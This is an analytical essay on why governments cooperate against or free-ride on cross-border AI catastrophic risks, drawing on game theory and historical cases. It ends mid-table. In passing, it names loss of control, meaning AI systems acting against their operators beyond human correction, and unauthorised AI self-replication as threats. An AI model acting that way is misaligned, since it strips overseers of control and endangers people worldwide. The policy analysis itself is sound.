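# Why states cooperate or free-ride on AI-enabled catastrophic risks that cross borders

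## Five reasons a state may fail to act

An AI-enabled catastrophic risk is a chance of mass harm across borders that artificial intelligence (AI) creates or increases. Governments can lower such risks by inspecting laboratories, testing AI models before companies release them, and prosecuting hackers. But each government has authority only over its own territory and pays for this work from its own budget, while much of the benefit may go to people abroad. Economists and political scientists have long studied the same problem in fisheries, ozone protection and climate policy, and many of the tools for judging whether a state will do its share come from that research.

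Suppose a small group rents a laboratory in one country. Its members lack the training to grow a dangerous virus, so they download an AI model published by a company in a second country, and the model helps them complete the steps at which they had failed. They release the virus in a third country, where most of the deaths occur. The government of the first country could have inspected the laboratory, but it had never considered an epidemic abroad a danger to itself. The government of the second could have required the company to test the model before publishing it, but it feared that rival states would pull ahead. The government of the third had a strong reason to act, but it had no authority in either of the other two countries.

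This is a case of biological misuse, in which people use AI to make or spread a pathogen. Cyber misuse is the use of AI to break into or disable computer systems, such as those that run hospitals or power grids. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse, which can happen without anyone malicious being involved. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for policymakers, classes biological and cyber attacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes attempts to draw "red lines" for AI that cover similar dangers, among them cyberattacks, help in producing weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission. How much harm makes a catastrophe is a matter of convention. *The AI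 Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population, with recovery still possible. Governments would care about far smaller events, and their incentives are much the same above and below that threshold.

The scenario involves an open-weight model, which may be a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) or an older one. Its developer has published the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A government can order a company to change a service that runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people in other countries have already downloaded.

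Stopping such an attack tends to protect many countries at once. If health officers contain an outbreak at its source, every country escapes it, including those that paid nothing. Economists call such protection a public good because everyone can benefit from it without using it up, and nobody can be excluded. *Why Cooperate?* (Whiteside 2009), a review of a book by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the standard example of a lighthouse, whose light serves every passing ship. A club good can also be shared without being used up, but its suppliers can exclude outsiders. A network through which governments warn one another of new computer intrusions is a club good, so its members have some leverage over a state that will not pay, because they can threaten to exclude it. They lack that leverage when the good is the prevention of an epidemic, because they cannot exclude any state from the benefit.

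### A game with 20 states

A game with invented numbers shows how states can fail to provide a public good that they all want. Each of 20 states decides once, with no treaty in place, whether to contribute to a shared protection. Each contribution takes 1 unit from the state that makes it and gives every state, including that one, 0.3 units. A state may contribute by paying for something, such as disease surveillance, or by giving something up, such as the early release of a powerful model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats both as forms of the same problem.

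| Number of other states that contribute | Result for a state that contributes | Result for a state that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 19 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

In every row, the state does better by 0.7 by not contributing. All 20 states can work this out, so none contributes and each ends with 0, even though each would have gained 5 if all had contributed. Each contribution costs 1 and creates benefits of 6 across the 20 states. Universal inaction is nevertheless the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

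Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Each player most prefers to hold back while all the others contribute (5.7 in the example), followed by everyone contributing (5), nobody contributing (0), and contributing alone (−0.7). Within a country, a government can resolve the dilemma with taxes and fines. No such authority exists between countries. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye 1985) points out that states therefore cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises.

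The one-shot game leaves out the fact that states interact repeatedly. A government that fails to act this year may find that others fail to act next year, and in theory that threat alone can sustain cooperation among sufficiently patient players. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, accepts the theory but doubts that it fits states, because it assumes that players never renegotiate and states often do. He argues that once three or more players can renegotiate, full cooperation may be out of reach, though partial cooperation may survive. The one-shot game is therefore too pessimistic as a forecast, but it still fairly describes the temptation to free-ride.

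### Telling the reasons apart

The state in the table is a free-rider, meaning that it values the shared protection but leaves others to provide it. The test for a free-rider is whether it would act if its own effort decided the outcome. This state would, because full protection is worth 6 to it and contributing costs 1. It holds back only because, in the actual game, its contribution gains it at most 0.3. Grey and Segerie describe the same problem in AI, where countries benefit when others restrict dangerous capabilities but each prefers to keep its own development advantages.

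A government may believe that the harm would fall almost entirely on other countries, so that full protection is worth 0.5 to it instead of 6. It would not spend 1 on protection even if its effort alone decided whether protection was achieved. This government is indifferent, meaning that it does not contribute because it sees little or no benefit to its own country, though it may be wrong about the benefit. Barrett also separates indifference from free-riding in environmental policy. He objects to treating countries as free-riders when they damage a shared resource and have no interest in protecting it.

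A third state would contribute if it trusted the others to do so. Suppose instead that the protection works only if all 20 states contribute, and is then worth 6 to each. (This is an extreme case of protection that depends on its weakest link.) A state that expects the other 19 to contribute gets 5 by joining them and 0 by holding back. If it expects even one of them to hold back, it gets −1 by contributing and 0 by holding back. Everyone contributing is now a Nash equilibrium, and so is nobody contributing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a state that holds back only because it isn't confident that others will act has an assurance problem. To tell such a state from a free-rider, one can ask what each would do if the others were certain to act. The state with an assurance problem would contribute, whereas the free-rider in the table would hold back to get 5.7 instead of 5.

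A state may need high confidence in each of the others before it contributes. It does better on average by contributing when the chance that all 19 others will contribute exceeds one in six. If the others decide independently, each must be about 91% likely to contribute for the joint chance to reach that level.

Barrett's *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* finds both motives in climate policy: countries are tempted to free-ride, and each may also be unwilling to cut emissions without assurances that others will do the same. Thresholds can make a problem more like an assurance game. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, if a catastrophe begins only past a known point, a large emitter that trusts enough others to cut emissions has a selfish reason to cut its own, and experiments with human subjects suggest that cooperation is then likely,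 especially when players can talk and watch one another. But uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious problem for AI, because nobody can say how many states must restrain themselves, or how much, before the danger recedes.

Some governments want the protection and would pay their share, but lack the capacity to supply it. They may have no laboratory that can identify a new virus, no police unit that can trace an intrusion, or no officials who can evaluate an AI model. One test for lack of capacity is whether the state would act if someone else paid and sent the trained people and equipment. A free-rider would also accept a contribution that costs it nothing, so a second test is whether the state could do the work within a reasonable time if its leaders ordered it, as a free-rider could.

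The last reason is that a state may gain from the risky activity itself or from a rival's loss. Suppose that contributing would require a state to give up an AI business worth 8 to it. With direct costs included, restraint would cost it 9, more than the 6 that full protection is worth, so it would rather nobody contributed than everybody did. A government that lets hackers on its soil damage a rival, and counts the damage as a benefit, is in much the same position. Such a state would refuse to contribute even if someone else paid its direct costs. Profit alone doesn't show that a state is in this position, because many free-riders also profit from risky activity. A state whose forgone business was worth 2 would still want universal restraint, but would hope to be the exception.

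In pure form, states in these five positions would answer the test questions as follows.

| Reason for inaction | Would it act if its own effort decided the outcome? | Would it act if others were certain to? | Would it act if someone else paid its direct costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | Yes | No | Yes |
| Indifference | No | No | Probably, since it loses nothing |
| Assurance problem | Yes | Yes | Yes, if money is all it risks |
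| Lack of capacity | It would want to, but could not | It would want to, but could not | Yes, if people and equipment come with the money |
| Gain from the activity or from a rival's loss | No | No | No |

### Why the diagnosis matters

A free-rider will act if holding back would leave it worse off. In the 20-state game, any penalty above 0.7 would be enough, provided somebody could be relied on to impose it. Penalties usually also hurt those who impose them, which Barrett regards as the main reason free-riding is so hard to deter. An assurance problem may be solved by less demanding measures, such as inspections or incident reports that let each state see what the others are doing. An indifferent government needs to learn that the harm would reach its own people, or to be compensated for helping. A state that lacks capacity needs money, training and equipment. A state that gains from the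 danger wants compensation for the gain it would give up as well as for the cost of helping. If nobody will offer that much, other states have to make the activity less profitable or defend themselves without that state's help.

Effective institutions seem to divide their work in a similar way. Penguin Random House's catalogue entry for a study of environmental institutions by Haas, Keohane and Levy lists three functions of effective institutions: building national capacity, improving the "contractual environment" in which states make and keep bargains, and raising governments' concern.

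The wrong remedy can do damage. Sanctions on a country that lacks laboratories leave it with less money to build them. Paying one free-rider encourages others to wait for an offer. Giving new laboratory equipment to a government that profits from the danger may increase that danger. The wrong remedy can also be unfair. Barrett holds that sanctions are acceptable only against free-riders, and that countries with no stake in the protection should receive compensation alongside any threat.

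The cases look alike from outside, though. Two countries may both lack a law on testing AI models, stay away from the talks and report nothing, one because it has no qualified staff and the other because it expects its neighbours to do the work. Their explanations do not settle which reason applies. A free-rider has reason to say it is waiting for others, and an indifferent government has reason to say it lacks money if that attracts grants. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that proceed more quickly. That description fits both a government that would adopt safeguards as soon as its rivals did and one that would welcome its rivals' safeguards and use the time to pull ahead.

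Past conduct is better evidence than statements, above all conduct at a moment when one condition changed and the rest stayed put: a grant arrived, a neighbour tightened its rules, an attack struck at home. Even then, motives mix. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when they would gain little by exploiting others, would lose little if others exploited them, and expect cooperation in return. Those conditions vary by degrees, and a government may feel some of the free-rider's temptation and some of the distrust at once. It may also hold different positions on different risks, so the analyst should put the questions about one measure at a time, in this order:

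1. If this government's own effort decided the outcome, would it want to act? This comes first because after a "no" it hardly matters what other states do.
2. If it would not, would it act once someone else paid the direct costs? A "yes" points to indifference, a "no" to gain from the activity or from a rival's loss.
3. If it would want to act, could it do the work if its leaders ordered it? If it could not, it lacks capacity.
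4. If it could, would it act if others were certain to? A "yes" points to an assurance problem, a "no" to free-riding.

When help or a change of circumstances removes one obstacle, the analyst has to go through the reasons again from the first, because another may still apply. A country that has just received its first good laboratory, for example, may still prefer to let its neighbours do the testing.

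## Whether a government sees a distant harm as its own

The first step in judging whether an inactive state is free-riding is to ask whether it would want to act if its own effort decided the outcome. The answer depends on how much harm the government expects at home and how much it cares about harm elsewhere. Suppose it could spend $1 billion on laboratory inspections that would lower the chance of an epidemic by one percentage point. The epidemic would do $20 billion of damage at home and $2,000 billion abroad. The expected benefit at home is only $0.2 billion, so a government that counts only its own losses will refuse. It would break even if it expected $100 billion of damage at home, or if it still expected $20 billion but valued each dollar of foreign losses at four cents.

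Governments do help with foreign disasters that they do not see as threats to themselves, usually when helping is cheap and the disaster is highly visible. In the few cases where they gave expensive help, it had organised support at home.

### Threat, security and conscience

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why a government comes to care about a danger that starts abroad. The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states form alliances against threatening states, which are not always the most powerful ones. In his account, a state's overall strength, closeness, ability to attack and apparent hostility all make it more threatening. A hostile neighbour with a modest army may therefore cause more alarm than a friendly superpower an ocean away.

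Walt's list was meant for states and fits AI-enabled catastrophic risks badly. A computer intrusion can come from any distance. An epidemic may begin with a small group that no intelligence service has heard of, and an AI system could get out of control without a hostile government being involved. If officials judge danger by proximity and intent, they will tend to overlook these risks until a familiar enemy is involved. They may worry about a rival's AI while paying little attention to a laboratory in a friendly country.

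Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave a different account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how an issue comes to be treated as a matter of security, a process they called securitization. Someone with standing, such as a president or a health minister, declares that an issue threatens the survival of something people value and demands measures outside normal politics. The issue becomes securitized only if the relevant audience accepts the claim, be it a parliament, the public or other governments. Two countries facing the same danger can therefore treat it differently. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, gives the example of COVID-19. British policymakers framed it as a security threat and so obtained resources they could not otherwise have obtained.

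Securitization does not always help other countries. Governments can use emergency powers to close borders and hoard vaccines as easily as to send help abroad. A government that fears attack may also guard its own targets and so divert attackers to targets in other countries, as the economist Todd Sandler has argued about terrorism.

The third account is that a government may act for moral reasons, because its citizens or leaders think they owe something to the victims. This corresponds to the four cents in the example. Motives are hard to observe, and politicians who want to help foreigners often argue that helping also makes their own country safer. The cost and timing of a response are better evidence of motive than these arguments. An expensive response that does nothing to protect the country paying for it suggests a moral motive, while a response that begins when the danger reaches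 the border suggests that the government fears for its own country.

### Cheap help and late help

Natural disasters abroad are a fair test of the moral account because an earthquake on another continent poses no danger to the United States. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, generally the first US agency to arrive, gave relief in 19% of them. The official criteria required that a response be in the US government's interest, but officials evidently read that requirement broadly.

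Eisensee and Strömberg mainly wanted to know whether television news affected which disasters received help. They could not simply compare disasters that made the news with those that did not, because severe disasters attract both reporters and aid. They therefore looked for factors that could keep a disaster off the evening news without changing how bad it was. They used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the time that the networks' evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

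A disaster during the Olympics was five or six percentage points less likely to receive relief than one on an ordinary day, and needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance. Among disasters that would make the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points, although the standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some disasters were certain to receive relief and many were certain not to, whatever the networks did.

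Coverage was very uneven. The networks reported around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic disasters but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that an African disaster needed 45 times as many deaths as a European one to have the same chance of coverage. *Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) analysed 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries and found a similar preference for sudden events. Earthquakes, accidents and wildfires drew disproportionate attention, while floods and droughts drew less. Coverage also rose strongly with the number of deaths. An epidemic that inspectors prevent causes no deaths, so it is unlikely to be covered.

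The US relief study measures a weak form of concern. For most of the period, an ambassador who declared a disaster could initially release no more than $25,000, and all the money came after the event. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that US voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though preparedness protects those same voters. Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) quotes their estimate that $1 of preparedness averts about $15 of future damage. A government may therefore neglect a danger that it accepts as its own, because its leaders will get little credit for a disaster that doesn't happen.

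The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was a harder case than a distant earthquake because the virus could travel. The order of events in 2014 gives some idea of why other governments acted.

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The World Health Organization (WHO) reports an outbreak in Guinea |
| June | The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières warns that the epidemic is out of control |
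| 20 July | An infected traveller flies from Liberia to Lagos, Nigeria |
| Early August | The United States and Spain fly home infected aid workers; WHO declares an international emergency |
| 16 September | President Obama announces a military mission of up to 3,000 personnel |
| 18 September | The UN Security Council, in Resolution 2177, calls the outbreak a threat to international peace and security |
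| 30 September | US doctors diagnose the first case outside Africa in someone who was not a medical evacuee |
| 6 October | A nurse in Spain becomes the first person known to have caught the virus outside Africa |
| December | The US Congress approves about $5.4 billion in emergency funds |

Governments did not wait for cases at home, since the military mission and the Council's resolution came before any rich country had a case other than patients flown in for treatment. But they did wait nearly six months, by which time more than 2,400 people had died. The Council acted only after an air traveller had shown how the virus could spread, and it justified its action on security grounds. Congress provided its largest sum after the cases in Texas and Spain.

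None of this shows whether governments acted out of fear or compassion, because the death toll and the danger to other countries were rising together. Historical ties also mattered, with the United States concentrating on Liberia, Britain on Sierra Leone and France on Guinea. The delay was expensive. At the end of July, WHO and the affected countries launched a $100 million response plan. Less than seven weeks later, the UN was asking for nearly $1 billion.

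In April 2004, Security Council Resolution 1540 declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a common threat before it had caused a catastrophe. The resolution followed the September 11 attacks and the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's network for selling nuclear technology. It binds every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep these weapons away from non-state actors, and the Council asked states for a first progress report within six months. Twelve years later, 17 states had never sent one, and many of the 176 that had reported still had large gaps in their laws and controls.

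The resolution applied to every state, but many governments regarded it as an answer to American and European fears. Officials in a small country where gun crime and drug trafficking were killing people every week had reason to give nuclear terrorism a low priority. A state's failure to report doesn't necessarily mean it is indifferent, however. A ministry with a handful of lawyers may lack the staff to report, and offers of assistance have led some states that had done little to participate.

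### Two expensive exceptions

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the strongest historical evidence that a state will sometimes accept heavy losses to help foreigners. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and the Royal Navy spent much of the next sixty years trying to stop other countries from trading slaves. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape studied the campaign in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) because they considered it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. Under their definition, an action counts as moral only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's own citizens worse off on balance.

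By their estimate, about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, and it cost 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols came to only 0.05% of national income, and compensation to slave owners added 0.09%. Nearly all the rest came from lost customs revenue, trade that British merchants gave up or lost to competitors, and higher sugar prices. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. The trade estimates are less certain than a naval budget, since they depend on a guess about how trade would have grown without abolition. But even if they were much lower, lost business would still be the main cost.

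Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the British understood the costs and had no hidden gain in view. Opponents publicized the costs loudly, and Parliament knew in 1833 that compensating slave owners would mean a substantial tax rise. The naval stations in West Africa were thousands of miles from the important sea routes and had little other use. The campaign also caused quarrels with France and the United States, which a government concerned only with its own security would have avoided.

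Most Britons already thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but there was no serious movement against it until the 1780s, so sympathy alone does not explain the motive either. Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with a historian of abolition, describes people who learned about the trade, were horrified, and did nothing. According to Kaufmann and Pape, the change came when Protestant Dissenters (Methodists, Baptists, Quakers and others outside the Church of England) made slavery part of a campaign against corruption in their own society. Although the victims were thousands of miles away, the Dissenters saw slavery as England's own sin and believed that God would punish England for it.

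Dissenters were always a minority, but neither main party could safely offend them. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about 21% of voters, while the gap between the two parties ranged from 4 to 16% of the vote from 1835 to 1857. By then the Foreign Office also had a department for the slave trade, and abandoning the patrols would have embarrassed Britain after decades of lecturing other countries. A newer study by Gwee and Tan supports the emphasis on conviction. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that they examined parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the dominant factor in support for keeping them.

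Contrary to the usual advice about cooperation, Kaufmann and Pape suggest that shared efforts can weaken a government's resolve, because each partner starts to ask whether it is doing more than its share. Britain, acting largely alone, could see itself as setting an example. For a long time the example didn't work. Slavers changed flags, and ships still carried about 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Britain eventually succeeded partly through coercion, including a short undeclared war on Brazil. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from this case that liberal states should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

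The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) is the nearest modern equivalent. In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to treat and prevent AIDS, mostly in Africa. The US government credits the programme with saving some 25 million lives. At the start it cost about 0.03% of US national income a year. That was roughly half the share Britain had spent on diplomacy, courts and patrols, and a tiny fraction of Britain's total loss. PEPFAR did not require American companies to give up a profitable trade.

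The motives were mixed here too. The Security Council had discussed AIDS in Africa as a security problem in January 2000, and US officials had warned that the disease could destabilise governments. But an epidemic in Botswana or Uganda put few Americans in personal danger. Evangelical Christians took up the cause, and Senator Jesse Helms, a lifelong opponent of foreign aid, asked in 2002 for $500 million to prevent mothers from passing the virus to their children. AIDS activists and many Democrats already supported the cause. Falling drug prices had also made success plausible. In 2001 one Indian manufacturer offered a year's treatment for about $350, when it had previously cost more than $10,000.

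In both countries, a religious constituency saw the cause as a test of its own society's conduct, and politicians gained by satisfying that constituency. Supporters could also point to identifiable victims and a specific task for the state, such as seizing slave ships or paying for HIV drugs. A permanent office then gave the policy defenders inside government, though they could not fully protect it. When a new US administration froze foreign aid in January 2025, it interrupted services that PEPFAR had funded for two decades.

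Two cases chosen because they were exceptional cannot show how often such coalitions fail to form. Kaufmann and Pape found only one case that clearly qualified as costly moral action. For AI, the slave trade is the more relevant case when a country is asked to give up a profitable activity, and PEPFAR is more relevant when it is asked for money. In both cases the harm was already happening, whereas people who want to prevent an AI-enabled epidemic have to campaign for victims nobody can yet identify.

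### What publics and officials think about AI

Concern about AI is common but varies widely between countries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. About half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Because the question was about daily life, somebody worried about losing a job would have given the same answer as somebody worried about a pandemic. The figures therefore cannot show that voters would support spending on catastrophic risks, let alone on risks to other countries.

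There is less evidence about officials. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people in late 2019 and 2020 who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Most doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe, and several expected governments to act only after one. A health security specialist said that in a crisis, British and American leaders would be obliged to put their own citizens first and would be "skewered" for doing anything else. Others, including one who compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, blamed a shortage of time and money.

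The interviews are too few and too old to describe current opinion, and the sample left out most of the world's governments. But they suggest that officials can take a danger seriously in private while their institutions ignore it. An official who worked on AI policy said they were "not sure" what the response would be in a big international crisis involving AI.

Governments outside the leading AI states talk mainly about getting access to the technology. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, many developing countries want computing power, training data and infrastructure more than they want regulations of their own. Middle powers are rich enough to have AI ambitions but lack companies to match the American and Chinese leaders. The same paper describes them as worried about being shut out of the technology and therefore less willing to govern it strictly. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly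 adopted a Chinese proposal, sponsored by more than 140 states, on helping countries build AI capacity.

Governments with these priorities may still care about catastrophe. A country with no frontier developer has little to restrain, and it may have no influence over how an American or Chinese company tests a model. It can do more about whether its hospitals and schools get useful software. Its officials may also remember the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when, as Wilkinson and colleagues point out, poorer countries had little influence over rules that affected them. To these officials, a proposal to restrict powerful AI can look like an attempt by those leading in AI to keep their advantage.

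Some governments believe that the risk is small. Suppose officials in the example think the $1 billion inspections would lower the chance of an epidemic by 0.01 percentage points instead of 1. The expected benefit to the world is then about $0.2 billion, so even a government that valued foreign lives as much as its own citizens' would decline to pay.

A government can have good reasons to estimate these risks as low. The risk from misuse depends on uplift, which is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools. Uplift is hard to measure because a model that answers virology questions correctly may still not give a beginner the practical skill to grow a virus. Estimates of loss of control depend on the behaviour of systems that developers have not yet built. A health minister with a limited budget also has to weigh these risks against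 malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

A low estimate of the risk can also be unreliable, because a government may adopt one that suits a domestic industry or keep an old one after the evidence has changed. Model capabilities have changed quickly enough that a view formed two years ago needs checking. Officials who have considered the question should be able to name a result that would change their minds, such as a trial in which novices with a model succeeded at laboratory tasks that novices without one failed. They should also be willing to pay for some of the testing, which usually costs much less than the policy in dispute. A government that neither names such a result nor looks for one probably hasn't considered the question.

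Shared assessments may narrow governments' disagreement about the danger. Scientists from more than 30 countries have contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which gives officials without their own laboratories a common starting point. But a report can only correct a mistaken estimate of the danger, so it won't change the mind of a government that accepts the estimate and expects other countries to suffer the damage.

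### Whether it takes a crisis

Several of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees expected disaster to come before reform. In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues based a strategy on a similar expectation. They argued that the leading states' pursuit of advantage, the weakness of international bodies and the companies' control of information had made binding agreement on AI nearly impossible. They thought rapid progress might become feasible only when the consequences of inaction grew too serious to ignore. They urged governments to draft treaties and give technical agencies emergency powers in advance, so that the response to a crisis would be quick and competent, though they did not hope for one.

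In the mechanism they describe, a shock makes the damage visible, and leaders frame it as a common danger. A few officials or experts temporarily gain the authority to override the usual objections. They then need an existing institution to act through, and enough governments with aligned interests to sustain the reform after public attention has moved on.

Chernobyl fits this account well. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and radioactive material drifted across Europe. By September governments had agreed on two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They could negotiate at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed. The banking crisis of 2007–08 also fits. It struck the major economies at the same time, regulators understood how it was spreading, and central banks had the authority to respond. Governments created the Financial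 Stability Board from an older forum and agreed on tougher capital rules for banks, known as Basel III.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 gives the argument less support. The malicious software locked files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and forced hospitals in England to cancel appointments. Britain then centralised its response to cyber emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues say the attack also clarified which targets states should leave alone, but they acknowledge that governments had developed the relevant UN norms as early as 2015 and that WannaCry produced little international governance. This suggests that a crisis can convince a government that a harm is its own without leading it to do much for other countries.

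COVID-19 is the most serious difficulty for the view that governments cooperate against harms they share. It killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. It harmed every major power, yet governments competed for vaccines and argued about the origin of the virus, and the Pandemic Agreement they eventually adopted leaves important commitments non-binding or undefined. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the failure to a weak WHO, politicised expertise and the temptation to blame particular countries. This is plausible, but they drew their conditions for success from the same few crises they use to illustrate them. Someone asked in 2019 whether a pandemic would meet those conditions might well have said yes, because WHO already existed and the harm would be shared.

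The 2014 Ebola outbreak had been a similar warning. WHO created a new emergencies programme after it, and governments promised to be better prepared. Six years later, most were no better prepared, and fear had faded. An expert told Nathan and Hyams that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget officials treat each emergency as an unpredictable exception.

A crisis is not always necessary, either. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves mention the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of gases under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A draft was ready years before governments would accept it, and no sudden disaster made them adopt it. Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 because a domestic coalition finally won, some twenty years after the campaign began. Patient campaigning inside an influential country, like a crisis, can change what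 governments believe about a danger.

How governments respond to an AI crisis would depend largely on the type of crisis. A failure that disabled banks in every large economy at once would resemble the 2008 financial crisis. An engineered epidemic with a disputed origin would be more like COVID-19, and each government could use it to accuse its rivals. A near miss might change policy without causing severe harm, but it might also pass unnoticed because news coverage focuses on events that kill people. Waiting for a crisis is most dangerous when the risk is loss of control over AI, because the event that convinces governments could be irreversible.

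### Signs that a government has changed its mind

Ministers can sign a declaration about catastrophic AI risks without giving up much, so speeches and signatures are poor evidence of concern. Spending is better evidence, particularly if it appears in the regular budget and survives a change of government. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Wilkinson and colleagues compare that sum unfavourably with what the largest AI companies spend. Comparing it with Britain's spending on threats the government undoubtedly considers its own, such as terrorism or flooding, would better show how the government sees the danger. It also matters what the money buys, because subsidies for domestic AI companies sometimes appear under the heading of security.

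Another sign that a government sees a distant harm as its own is a responsible agency, meaning that after an outbreak or intrusion, officials can say who is in charge and that person can give orders to a laboratory or company. An advisory body with no powers suggests curiosity about a risk more than a decision to manage it. An agency's name is weak evidence. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which might signal a stronger claim on defence budgets or a narrower view of which dangers count. The institute's staffing and legal powers would be more informative than its name.

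Exercises are good evidence of whether a government has accepted a danger as its own, because they take up senior officials' time. A government that has accepted a danger will rehearse its response with the ministers who would have to decide, and will later correct the faults it finds. For AI-enabled risks, the scenario should sometimes begin in another country or do its worst damage there. If every exercise begins when the threat reaches the border, the government has probably accepted responsibility for protecting its own population but not for stopping an attack elsewhere that its own laboratories or companies might make possible.

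All of these signs are easier for rich states to show, so a country's effort should be measured against its means. A small country cannot be expected to fund a testing institute, but it can name a contact who answers at night, ask for training and release staff to attend it.

The most convincing evidence that a government sees a distant harm as its own is its willingness to burden its people for the sake of victims abroad. It might prosecute hackers who have attacked only foreigners, or delay a profitable product that mostly endangers other countries. Paying for meetings and inspectors shows some concern, but a state that also accepts lost business is treating the harm as its own. In the British campaign against the slave trade, patrols and diplomacy accounted for about 3% of the total cost, and most of the rest was lost business.

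## How national efforts combine

A government that wants protection from a distant danger must work out what its own effort would add to everyone else's. Ten million dollars for vaccine research could produce a vaccine that every country uses, or duplicate one that a foreign laboratory is about to finish. The same money spent on inspecting laboratories might achieve very little if a neighbour inspects none. The 20-state game left this problem out because each contribution was worth 0.3 units to every state, however many others contributed.

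### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists traditionally assumed that the supply of a public good was the sum of what everyone provided. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n states and X is the protection they all receive.

| Form | Formula | Protection if five states supply 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units | Whose extra unit would help |
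|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | 15 | Any state's |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 1 | Only that of the state supplying 1 |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | 5 | Only that of the state supplying 5 |

Under aggregate effort, a state can cut its contribution and still get most of the benefit, so it is always tempted to free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, a state that does less than the others lowers its own protection by the full amount. It has little to gain by free-riding, but it may still hold back because it fears that another state will do less and its own extra effort will be wasted. This is an assurance problem. Under the best-shot rule, one state's effort protects everyone, so the others can stop contributing. If several states could provide that protection, each may wait for another to start.

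Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall in a public good tends to be smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each member doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the prediction on human subjects in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) and found the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

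When players move in sequence, those who move later can respond to what others have done. In 1990 the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published experiments in which groups of 14 to 16 people chose their efforts simultaneously under a weakest-link rule, where the group's result depends on its lowest effort. Within ten rounds, most players had dropped to the lowest level. Governments that cannot observe one another's inspections are in much the same position, and may all end up doing very little even though none wants to cheat.

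### One weak state out of five

Suppose five states each handle a fifth of the world's orders for synthetic DNA, some of which could help a buyer build a pathogen. Four of them stop 95% of risky orders and the fifth stops 20%. The average is 80%, so an attacker who picks a country at random has a 20% chance of getting an order through. An attacker who knows which state is weakest, and can order from it, has an 80% chance, however well the other four screen their orders.

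The average and the minimum also give different advice about where to spend money.

| Change | Average share stopped | Minimum share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% |
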